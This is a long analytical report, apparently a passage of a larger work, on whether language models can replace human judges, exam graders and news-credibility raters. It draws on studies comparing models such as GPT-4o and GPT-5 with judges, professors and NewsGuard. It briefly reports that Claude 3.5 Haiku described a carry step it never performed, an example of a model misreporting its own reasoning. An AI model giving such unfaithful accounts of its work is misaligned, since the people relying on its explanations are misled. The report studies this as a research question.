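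Models can differ from each other much more than one model differs between runs. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports what five systems advised when someone could make more money by breaking a contract and still compensate the other party in full. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 percent of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. GPT-5's advice was completely consistent, but lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether such a breach is acceptable. Anyone who relies on one model's advice therefore takes a side in that argument by choosing the model.

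### How much judges vary

The critics compare the model with a competent person, so the models' instability has to be compared with that of judges. Each of the 500 cases split its panel two to one, so two judges picked at random from the same panel would have disagreed two times out of three, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. This isn't a fair measure of judges in general, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases for the disagreement. The sentencing study that Sibony and Sunstein cite is better evidence. In that study, the sentences given by two randomly chosen judges differed on average by half the length of the average sentence.

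Rerunning a model corresponds to giving one judge the same case again, which courts don't do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) approximates this with bail decisions. It matches each case with a similar one before the same judge and checks whether the judge made the same decision about releasing the defendant on a personal bond, a promise to return to court. Most judges decided both cases the same way between 60 and 80 percent of the time. When the similar case came from a different judge, agreement was only slightly better than random guessing.

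A model with 70 percent stability agrees with itself in 58 percent of pairs of runs, which is a little worse than most of these judges. But few questions made the models that unstable. Over all 500 questions, even Gemini 1.5 would have agreed with itself in at least about three quarters of pairs, and Claude 3.5 in about 95 percent. By this rough comparison, the models were at least as steady as the judges, although their questions were harder. The comparison favors the models, though, because they saw identical text, while the judges saw two different defendants. Some of the judges' apparent inconsistency must be a response to things missing from the researchers' data, such as what the defendant said in court.

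So the first half of step 3 in the critics' argument, that a model's answers vary from run to run, doesn't distinguish models from judges. A litigant faces a good deal of chance with either, and with judges most of it comes from which judge the court assigns. The second half of step 3 is about whether the model's answers match those a competent judge would give, and testing that requires an experiment in which both decide the same case.

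### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had already run such an experiment with human judges. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal, with made-up briefs about a single, easily understood legal issue. The case had four versions, in which the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and an earlier decision either supported or opposed the conviction under appeal.

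The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Yet in their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, and did not mention the defendant's character. Law professors surveyed had wrongly predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

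Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same case and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges (the original abstract counts 32). Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the pattern among the judges. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90 percent of cases and the students in 85 percent.

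*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Posner and Saran had Claude write and then lightly edited, describes how they then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

Unlike the Turing tests, this was a controlled experiment, and it shows that GPT-4o did not respond to sympathy and precedent as experienced judges did. But the human figures are imprecise. The 31 judges were split into four groups of about eight, so each comparison sets roughly 16 judges against 15. With groups of that size, a measured difference can be off by as much as 35 points in either direction. Sympathy probably influenced the judges, but the true effect could be anywhere from 15 to 75 points, and the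 experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent.

Other experiments also found that sympathy influences judges. In one, described by researchers on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, judges had to rule on whether a jail could strip-search every new inmate. They were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the challenger was a college student arrested at a protest than when the challenger was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would apply to all inmates.

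### A car accident in another state

The second comparison used a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case in which the parties disagreed about which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. The choice of law mattered because, in some versions of the case, the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

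American courts settle such questions by either an older *rule* or a newer *standard*. Under the rule, the judge applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under the standard, the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If two Nebraskans collide in Kansas, Kansas law applies under the rule, but Nebraska law usually applies under the standard because both of them live there. Klerman and Spamann varied where the court sat (Wyoming or South Dakota), how Kansas and Nebraska were connected to the accident and the parties, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. This produced eight versions of the case, each given to seven or eight judges.

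They found weak evidence at best that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, the two researchers say that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the old rule instead, and that the judges somewhat favoured plaintiffs.

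Posner and Saran later gave this case to GPT-5. It reached the legally correct result in every run, whereas the judges did so in about half of cases. Like Klerman and Spamann, Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error. This scoring is harsh on people, because a standard deliberately leaves room for discretion, and a judge who uses that discretion to reach a defensible but unusual result counts as wrong. Departures from the rule are harder to excuse, because the rule depends only on where the accident happened. Posner said in a lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the judges had also made occasional factual and legal errors.

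GPT-5's perfect score is consistent with the instability of the older models because the tasks differ. A careful student could look up and apply the answer to the choice-of-law case, so it is closer to long multiplication than to an appeal that divides judges. Both original experiments had also been public for years, so the models' training data may have included them. A more revealing test of GPT-5 would be a question that the law does not settle but judges must still decide.

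### The better judge, or the worse one?

The simplest reading of the two experiments is that the models were the better judges. A judge's job is to follow the law, and the researchers had chosen the defendant's character because it had no legal relevance. Two people in the same legal position should get the same result even if one is more likeable. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, seems to see her own job as following the law. In a 2025 column about the war-crimes study, written with Rapoport, she says that if the law forces her to set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote to urge the higher court to reconsider.

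Posner and Saran instead argue, in a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o behaved like the students. They say it must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

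That argument is hasty, because although experienced judges are surely better than students overall, they need not be better in every respect in which the two groups differ. Long experience may also make people more willing to trust a first impression of a defendant. And if the judges had been using wisdom they could defend, we might expect to find some trace of it in their written reasons.

The idea that judges departed from the law out of wisdom fits the car accident case even less well. If they had done so out of concern for the people involved, sympathy should have affected their rulings, but it had no detectable effect. Judges who applied the old rule in a court that had replaced it seem to have acted more from habit than from wisdom, though some may have thought that capping an injured person's damages was unjust.

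However, following the law is not always clearly a virtue. Spamann and Klöhn describe the war-crimes precedent as weak, so a good judge might reasonably have given it little weight, and GPT-4o may have followed it too closely. Another problem is that prompting did not change the model's approach. Legal systems rely on judges to notice the rare case that a rule's drafters did not foresee, and a judge who dismisses every unusual fact as irrelevant will miss it. Neither experiment tested for this, because the unusual facts in both were irrelevant.

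The experiments therefore leave it unclear whom the model should match. Step 1 of the critics' argument refers to the answer "a competent person" would have given. Addition has only one such answer, but in these appeals it could be the one law professors expected, the one students gave or the one judges gave, and these differ.

### Objections to AI judges

*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), makes the most detailed case against using language models in court. They address both people who want models to decide whole cases and people with more modest plans, such as the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom, who asked chatbots whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. They say such uses have to bridge two gaps.

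The *reliability gap* is that small changes to the prompt, the settings or the model can reverse the answer. Later evidence supports this. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers systematically reworded questions about 138 insurance disputes. Newer models' answers were unstable when the wording changed, and about a fifth were wrong, with no dependable sign of which. Two opposing lawyers would certainly word the question differently, and a vote among identical runs would not fix the instability, because every run would use the same wording.

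The *epistemic gap* is that a perfectly reliable method may still measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues imagine a flawless survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. Likewise, a model's consistent answer about what a word means is useful only if it tracks how the relevant people use the word. Daniel Ho of Stanford similarly says in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that people wrongly assume a chatbot is "a lookup engine for American English" and forget how companies train and tune these models to give particular kinds of output.

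*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, illustrates the second gap. It compares three models with three people as graders of legal reasoning. When grading how comprehensive the reasoning was, the models agreed with each other at 0.41 and the people at 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the models' scores correlated only weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the models consistently followed a shared pattern of their own. That may be right, but the people agreed so little that their average is very noisy, and no scores could correlate strongly with it. It seems more troubling that the quality of a model's reasoning was almost no guide to whether its prediction matched the court's decision.

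Grimmelmann and colleagues regard this disconnection as the central problem. Society usually accepts judicial opinions as legitimate because they record a judge's principled work from the sources to a conclusion. A persuasive opinion used to be decent evidence of that work. Language models can write the opinion without doing the work, so persuasiveness is now weak evidence of it. This is also an answer to the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argued in 2019 that we should accept an AI judge if its opinions persuade people as well as human judges' do.

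They leave open whether a machine could ever have the moral faculties that judging might require. They claim that judging is a social process with standards of rationality, and that nobody has yet shown how a language model's output meets those standards. They compare the work still needed to the development of trademark surveys, which courts now accept as evidence because people worked out how to conduct them properly.

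### A test with the answer hidden

One of their objections was that no experiment could show a model's interpretation to be correct, since the law has no accessible ground truth. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded by creating a ground truth from real contracts. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked people and language models to predict the term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance. Law students did barely better, experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time, and language models were right 88 percent of the time.

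Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and one third from the wording of the particular contract. When they rewrote other terms of a contract, the models' predictions about the hidden term changed accordingly. The models predicted normal commercial terms almost perfectly. They predicted unusual terms correctly about 60 percent of the time, which was still better than every human group.

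This is good evidence against the claim that models' legal readings cannot be tested, and it shows that models can respond to the text in front of them. It is weaker evidence about real disputes. The parties had thought of and agreed on the hidden terms, whereas a court has to fill gaps where they did neither, perhaps because they would never have agreed. Arbel and Hoffman exclude deliberate disagreement from their claim but think the results probably carry over to many terms that parties simply left out. They may be right, but nobody can check, because there is no original term to compare with the model's answer.

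The method also does not extend to split appeals. A prediction about a contract can match what its authors intended, but when judges disagree over whether a restriction on speech is broader than necessary, there is no hidden meaning for a prediction to match.

### Predicting a judge and being one

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that people should not hand cases over to a future model even if it perfectly predicts what a good judge would decide. By step 1 of the critics' argument, people could hand cases over to such a model.

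He imagines two creatures. A Martian knows the position of every particle and calculates what ink will end up on the page of a judgment. A "syntax monster" knows every statistical pattern in written texts and works out the same judgment, word for word, from the parties' documents. Both announce that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only answer that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster can only answer that certain characters regularly follow others. Neither answer attempts to justify taking Tom's money, whereas a human judge's reasons do, even if they are bad.

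The argument then runs:

1. A decent legal system requires a judge to reach the right result on the basis of reasons that could justify it.
2. An AI system reaches its results on the basis of correlations, however accurate they are.
3. Correlations explain or predict a decision, but cannot justify it.
4. So an AI system's decisions always lack something that a legal decision needs, even when they are identical to a good judge's.

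He thinks the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist relies on correlations too. It could even replace a newspaper's literary critic, if the editor cares only about the text. In this report's terms, he thinks the same output is enough for some tasks, but judging also requires something like the same process.

Premise 2 is the most doubtful. A human judge's brain also consists of particles that obey physical laws, so the Martian could describe her ruling without mentioning reasons, but that would not show that she had none. Ebrahimi Afrouzi himself says that the choice of description proves nothing either way, and he stipulates that the monster works from correlations alone. But a stipulation about the monster does not establish what a language model does. GPT-4o's decisions changed when the precedent changed but not when the defendant became more likeable.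 A system that responded to legal reasons would behave this way, but so would one that had merely learned how judicial opinions usually go.

Premise 1 is also a problem for human judges. If the war-crimes experiment is right, many of them upheld or reversed a conviction partly because of how they felt about the defendant, and then wrote opinions about precedent. Their stated reasons were the right kind of answer to Tom's question, but not the real basis of the decision. In the lecture that University of Chicago Law School reports, Posner says it isn't clear that the reasons models give are what motivates their decisions either. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small example, because it described carrying a 1 that nobody could find in its computation. Posner also speaks of a "paradox of the official story". Models learn law from published opinions, which record how judges justify their decisions and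 not how they make them.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that his premise states an ideal, and that judges who fall short of it can at least attempt it. An appeals court can tell such a judge to reconsider, and colleagues can press her on a weak point. This reply has some force, but it shifts the argument from how a decision is made to who can be held accountable for it. Posner reaches a similar conclusion. Courts sit in a hierarchy and respond to political and social pressure, which he thinks would be hard to reproduce with machines. For a very close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Judge Shull did flip a coin, and Virginia could hold him accountable by removing him from office.

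Nobody has a perfect predictor of court decisions. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three other leading models on every case argued on the merits in the Supreme Court's term beginning in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated how well they did.

### An arbitrator that drafts the award

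Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree in advance to accept someone else's decision. The American Arbitration Association, one of the largest arbitration organisations, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The association's head, Bridget McCormack, is a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court. Feiner writes that McCormack's work there included reviewing complaints that lower judges had ignored key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case.

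The system first handled construction disputes argued only in documents, so it didn't have to question witnesses or decide which of them was lying. It reads the submissions, assesses each claim and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final award. The system's main advantages are speed and lower cost, which can determine whether a small builder pursues an unpaid bill at all.

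Several objections to AI judges are weaker here because the parties have consented, the decision binds nobody else, and many construction disputes turn on what a contract says and what a contractor delivered. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracts could include "Choice of Model" clauses naming the model whose interpretation will count, much as contracts now name the state whose law applies. The parties would have good reason to negotiate over such a clause, since the advice from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on breaking a contract differed so much.

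How much the human review protects the parties depends on what the reviewer does. A person who checks the draft against the documents can catch an invented fact, a missed claim or a faulty calculation. These are probably the most common complaints, and the ones McCormack used to hear. But in the 500-question study, an expert read opposite answers from the same model and found sound legal analysis in all of them. A reviewer who asks only whether the draft is defensible would approve either answer, and the losing party would never learn that another run might have favoured it. The reviewer could guard against this by reaching a view before reading the draft, or by asking for the best draft in favour of each side. Both take longer, which reduces the savings. If the review fails, the parties have little recourse, because American courts overturn arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, which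 usually don't include ordinary mistakes about the law.

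## Exam grades and ratings of news outlets

Eric Posner, who also compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with federal judges, had ChatGPT grade a large contracts exam months after he had graded it himself and released the results. He and a research assistant gave it little guidance, but its grades still correlated very highly with his, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*

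Grading leaves more room for disagreement than arithmetic, but less than a legal appeal that divides the judges. No rule fixes whether an essay deserves 68 or 71, but an essay that one competent marker fails will seldom get top marks from another. Models also come fairly close to people at grading, which makes it a good case for asking how close they need to be.

### Regrading 205 law exams

Posner and five other law professors then ran a larger test, reported in *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 graded final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations from leading American law schools, which the professors had already graded for real students. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of papers as 205. GPT-5 sometimes had little guidance and sometimes had a detailed rubric, which lists what an answer should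 contain and how much each part is worth.

GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at up to 0.80 without guidance and up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric. These are the best results from several exams and prompts, so the correlation on a new exam would probably be lower.

A correlation of 0.93 still leaves a fair amount of disagreement. If both sets of grades follow bell curves, the chance that the professor and the model put two randomly chosen students in opposite orders is

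1/2 − arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. This gives 12 percent at 0.93, or about one pair of students in eight, and about one pair in five at 0.80.

Professors who regrade the same exams also reverse the order of some pairs. The Law School's article reports that the model's agreement with a professor sometimes approached the professor's agreement with her own later grades. Even equal agreement would not mean that the model grades as she does. Suppose each of her grades is her settled view of the paper plus a chance deviation that depends on the day. If her settled views have a variance of 90 and the deviations a variance of 10, two rounds of her own grading correlate at 90/100, or 0.90. A model that always returned her settled view would correlate with either round at √0.90, or about 0.95, because only one of the two sets of grades would include chance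 deviations. A model whose grades had no chance deviations but reached only 0.90 would therefore depart from her settled view on some papers.

Posner doubts that a single professor is the right standard. He says there is no objective grade, only "a distribution of reasonable grades" for each exam. Graders get tired, and the first papers in a pile affect how they see the later ones, so when a professor and a model disagree, the professor may be wrong. To find out, researchers would have to give the same papers to several professors and see whether the model's grades fall within their range. Daniel Schwarcz, another of the six researchers, told Artificial Lawyer that "we don't yet know whether AIs are as reliable as humans in grading exams" (*AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors*, 2025).

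### What a correlation leaves out

A model can correlate perfectly with a professor and give nearly every student a different grade. Here is an invented class of four.

| Student | Professor's grade | Model's grade | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Ben | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Carla | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Dev | 90 | 85 | −5 |

The model's grade is always 40 plus half the professor's, so the correlation is exactly 1. But the professor's grades span 30 points and the model's only 15. If the pass mark were 65, Ana would fail with the professor's grade and pass with the model's. If a distinction required 90, Dev would earn one with the professor's grade but not with the model's.

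The difference in means shows whether the model's grades are too high overall. Here the averages are 77.5 and 75, so they are too high by 2.5 points. We need a measure of absolute agreement, such as *quadratic weighted kappa*, to see how close the individual grades are. Kappa compares the average squared gap between the two grades with the average we would expect if the model's grades were shuffled at random among the students. The actual squared gaps are 100, 25, 0 and 25, which average 37.5. The expected average after shuffling is 162.5, the sum of the two variances (125 and 31.25) and the squared difference in means (6.25). Kappa is then 1 − 37.5/162.5, or about 0.77.

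| Statistic | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | Do the model's grades rise and fall in step with the professor's? |
| Difference in means | 2.5 points | Is the model too generous or too harsh overall? |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.77 | How close are the grades of individual students? |

The statistic that matters depends on how the grades are used. Many American law professors grade on a curve, which means they rank the papers and then give out set proportions of each grade. Only the order counts, so this model would do no harm. Jack Graves, a law professor at Syracuse, lets ChatGPT grade first and spot-checks the results. He says in ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams* that consistency is "the No. 1 concern" on a curve. But a high correlation is not enough when a particular mark has its own consequences,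 as a pass mark does.

Al Zubaer and colleagues measured absolute agreement by having 27 models grade student solutions to two German law cases on a scale from 0 to 18, with and without a sample solution and a rubric. On a public law exam, GPT-5 with both aids reached a kappa of 0.911, the same as the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who had his rubric. But that exam had only 16 papers, and the best result from 27 models and four kinds of prompt is usually partly luck. On a take-home criminal law case, with 71 papers averaging more than 6,500 words, no model did better than 0.599. Without a human figure for that case, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to the models.

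### Middling marks at British universities

British universities sort marks into bands, usually without grading on a curve. A First is 70 and above, followed by an upper second, a lower second, a third and a fail. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, tested whether models could put essays into the right band. According to the University of Cambridge, 125 students at three universities volunteered 761 psychology essays they had submitted for real assessments. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them.

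Durham University's *Using AI for marking* reports that the models put 63 percent of the Cambridge essays in the right band, 53 percent of those from Nottingham and 35 percent of those from Manchester Metropolitan. Matching bands is a harsher test than correlation, so these figures look much worse than a correlation of 0.93. The middle bands are ten marks wide. If essays are spread evenly across a band, two markers who differ by four marks will put 40 percent of them in different bands. Agreement of 63 percent may therefore reflect ordinary differences between markers. The Manchester Metropolitan figure is harder to explain this way. Marks tend to cluster, and someone who gave every essay the most common band might have done about as well.

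The errors followed the pattern in the invented class. In *AI与人*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) says that the models took a few marks off essays that people had given 75 and added a few to essays that people had given 50. The Cambridge researchers conclude that people are more willing than models are to single out exceptional or weak work. They may be right, but a second human marker would show some of the same pattern. An essay that got 75 is more likely than most to have been marked generously, so a second marker would on average give it a lower mark. Having a second person mark the essays would show how much of the pattern is peculiar to models.

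OpRaise also had the models mark the same essay repeatedly at different times, and the scores hardly changed. 张 takes this as a sign that the models match patterns of language and don't understand the essays, but a marker who understood an essay perfectly would also give it the same mark twice. Because the scores are so stable, a student whose good essay got a middling mark would gain little from having it marked again.

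All three models gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, which is better evidence for 张's view. It is still ambiguous, because good students may write more and use a wider range of words. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to pad an essay without improving its argument and see whether its mark rises.

*AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes another British study, which looked at the separate criteria that make up a mark. The models tended to mark higher than people. Their overall marks were fairly close to human marks on average, but their marks on individual criteria differed considerably. Errors can cancel in a total, as they did in Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates of what people ate. A model that is too generous about structure and too harsh about evidence may give a fair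 overall mark of 62 but mislead the student about what to improve. William Kay of Cardiff University, one of the researchers, concluded that generative AI cannot yet mark subjective written work as reliably as people do, even after extensive training.

The law professors' rubrics probably explain much of the difference between their results and these. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five recent models with human markers on structured physics questions, essays and plots. They found that the models' marks are valid to the extent that markers can tie marks to explicit criteria. A professor can list in advance the issues a student should spot in a contracts exam, but it is much harder to list what makes a psychology essay original.

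### Rating 2,286 news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (*PNAS*, October 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues examined how models arrive at judgements that match people's. They had six models rate news websites as reliable or unreliable, then compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, an organisation whose staff assess news sites for accuracy, editorial standards and openness about ownership. Each model was given the text of an outlet's homepage and run at temperature 0, with no definition of "reliable". All six models produced usable ratings for 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard considered 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

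The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. These errors matter more if people mostly read reliable outlets. If ninety out of a hundred outlets were reliable, Llama 4 Maverick would flag about 32 of those ninety and at most ten unreliable ones, so roughly three in four of its warnings would be wrong.

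A second set of expert ratings, from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, covered 916 of the same outlets. The models' agreement with these ratings often exceeded 90 percent for outlets of high or low credibility. The models disagreed with each other about outlets in the middle. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of them unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly between reliable and unreliable.

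Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where extreme rhetoric and misinformation often occur together, rather than to partisan preferences in the models. They think the models therefore treat a sober conservative paper like a conspiracy site that uses some of the same words. When asked which words on a page had determined its rating, the models often gave "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news" for reliable ones.

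Loru and colleagues then gave the models only the web address, without the homepage. Gemini's F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. GPT-4o mini therefore barely needed the page. It may have learned the outlets' reputations in training, perhaps including the experts' own ratings, since Media Bias/Fact Check publishes them, so its agreement with the experts may come partly from memory.

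Relying on reputation is reasonable, and people do it every time they trust a newspaper without checking its facts. But reputation doesn't help with an outlet that nobody has written about. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) built its prompts on fact-checkers' own criteria and had a model rate vancouvertimes.org from its name alone. The model returned −1, meaning that it could not predict a rating, which is a much better response than a confident guess.

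### Fifty people in Rome

Loru and colleagues compared procedures by having people and a model go through the same steps. They recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in judging sources. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, then looked at six Italian news sites, reading up to two articles on each. They scored every site from 1 to 5 on each chosen criterion and said whether it was reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same in stages, with separate copies choosing the criteria, fetching the pages, scoring each criterion and giving the verdict. Some sites blocked the program, which left 27 rated by both the participants and the model.

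Gemini caught all the unreliable sites but also rejected many reliable ones, including 77 percent of those the participants had called reliable. The participants did no better than guessing by NewsGuard's standard, so we can infer little from the 77 percent figure about whether Gemini was wrong.

Gemini and people both put factual accuracy first. Gemini also consistently ranked openness about ownership among its top three criteria, while people seldom chose it and often put it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Gemini's ranking barely changed at different temperatures.

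Loru and colleagues treat these differences as evidence that models judge by other means than people do. But they also point out that NewsGuard's staff examine ownership, among other things, so Gemini's stated criteria were closer to the experts' than the volunteers' were. The critics' argument about delegation compares a tool with a competent person. Differing from fifty untrained volunteers in the direction of the professionals does little to show that a model fails that comparison, at least in its choice of criteria.

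How a rater ranks the criteria is also weak evidence of what the rater does next. Gemini could rank factual accuracy first without checking any facts, and its instructions limited it to the outlet's own pages. The people were not much better placed to check facts, because their whole session took 15 to 20 minutes, which left about three minutes for each site.

### "Epistemia"

Loru and colleagues call the danger they see *epistemia*, which they define as "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". A later paper, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025), describes it as "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Walter Quattrociocchi, who worked on both papers, has also called it a flaw in how people interpret the models, in Scientific American's *What we risk when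 we confuse AI and human intelligence*. The term therefore sometimes describes how a rating was produced and sometimes a reader's mistake about the rating. The second meaning seems more useful, because a reader can make that mistake about a human expert too. Under the first meaning, the volunteers in Rome also showed some epistemia, since they too judged accuracy by plausibility.

Quattrociocchi's claims in the magazine go beyond the data. He writes that models often match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning", and that people, unlike models, drew on external facts and experience in their justifications. The methods section of the *PNAS* paper, however, reports that participants gave scores and a yes-or-no answer, and describes no written justifications from them to compare with the model's. His summary also wrongly suggests that the fifty people and the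 six models rated the same sites. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash was compared with the people.

The later paper makes a more general argument, that text generation is a random walk between words in which learned probabilities determine each step. Since nothing directs the walk towards truth, the paper argues, a bigger model produces likelier text but not more valid text. But this description fits GPT-5.5's multiplication equally well. Each digit is also a step in a walk, yet the walk nearly always ends at the correct product. Whether the output is correct depends on the computation that sets the probabilities. In Llama 3.1, researchers found that part of this computation was addition. Whether anything comparable happens when a model rates a newspaper is an open question, which the random-walk description doesn't answer.

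### If the ratings match, do the reasons matter?

Schwarcz told Leiter Reports, in *AI grades law school exams about as well as human law professors* (2025), that students should not use AI to write exam answers, because an exam is supposed to show their own reasoning. He thinks it matters much less who or what does the grading, which exists "simply to generate reliable, consistent evaluations". On this view, a model that produces the right grades has done all that grading requires, whatever its reasons.

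The best reply is that raters who agree on every case tested so far may disagree on new ones. Suppose two raters agree about every news outlet today, but one examines the articles and the other remembers reputations. If a new owner buys a respected paper and fills it with invented stories, the first rater will notice, but the second will keep recommending the paper until its training data reflect the paper's new reputation. We could predict this difference by knowing how each rater judges outlets, but not from their past agreement alone.

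If a model gives exam essays higher marks for length and vocabulary, this may do little harm while students write for human readers, because better essays tend to have more of both. Once students know that a model is marking their essays, they can pad them, which will make length a weaker sign of quality and the model's marks less accurate. Students can also exploit a human marker's known weaknesses, but the same model may mark thousands of students' essays.

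This argument depends on reasons being a guide to future answers, but it doesn't require any view about whether models understand what they read. Researchers could test it directly by putting one outlet's articles under another outlet's name and checking whether the rating follows the articles or the name. This would be far more informative than asking the model for keywords, which are also output and may not reflect how it reached the rating. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described a carry that it never performed. Keywords about transparency therefore don't prove that a model weighed transparency, nor do keywords such as "trump" prove that it merely reacted to a name.

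People's stated reasons are not much more reliable. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment wrote about precedent, although the defendant's character seems to have influenced them more. A professor who has read eighty exams may sincerely attribute a 68 to weak analysis when the real cause was the brilliant exam just before it. If we could delegate only to raters whose reasons are known and good, much human grading would be ruled out too.

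A rubric gives the professor and the model the same criteria, and the rise in agreement from 0.80 to 0.93 suggests that this brings their grades closer together. But they may still apply the criteria differently, as the marks on separate criteria in the Cardiff researcher's study show. Posner also acknowledges that a detailed rubric leaves less room to reward a creative answer that the rubric's author did not foresee. Part of the improved agreement may therefore come from making the professor's judgement more mechanical rather than from improving the model's.

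The other reply to Schwarcz is that someone has to answer for a grade. A student with a 62 may ask why it wasn't a 65, and expects the person who replies to be able to change it. Talmi says in an announcement by ai@cam (2026), Cambridge's AI programme, that assessment is part of how "students feel seen, standards are upheld, and trust is maintained". Many students told the OpRaise researchers that they would feel cheated if a model marked their work. In one part of the project, staff and students could not tell the models' comments from human ones of the same length, yet they thought less of the comments once they knew a model had written them. They presumably missed having a person behind the comments, since the wording hadn't changed.

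Schwarcz himself takes this objection seriously. He told ABA Journal that he won't let AI grade first, because students expect a human grader and it would be unfair to deprive them of one without their agreement. This is consistent with his view about the purpose of grading, but it makes the objection depend on what students expect. The objection would be much weaker if a class agreed to machine grading and the professor reread any paper on request. Professors would still lose what a reader of Leiter Reports described as one of the few honest ways to see what their students have learned. Graves replies in effect that he can ask the model which ten issues his students struggled with most, and that its recall of the papers is better than his.

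Whether matching ratings are enough therefore depends partly on the observer. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* borrows the computer science concept of behavioural equivalence, in which two systems are equivalent *for a given observer* if that observer cannot see any difference between them. A professor and a model might be equivalent for an employer who sees only a final grade, but not for a student who reads the marks on each criterion, or for an examining board that sees how few Firsts the model awards. A test of whether outputs match has to include every output that someone will use.

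Schwarcz recommends that professors grade first and then have a model look for discrepancies, and OpRaise likewise recommends using models at most as a second pair of eyes. This avoids much of the dispute, because the professor remains responsible for the grade and for the reasons. But if the professor of the four invented students rechecked every gap of ten points or more, she would reread only Ana's paper and find no error in the grade, because the gap comes from the model's narrow range. She should first double each of the model's grades and subtract 80, which turns 70, 75, 80 and 85 into 60, 70, 80 and 90. In a real class, any gap that remained after such a correction would be worth a second look.

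## Language models answering as survey and experiment participants

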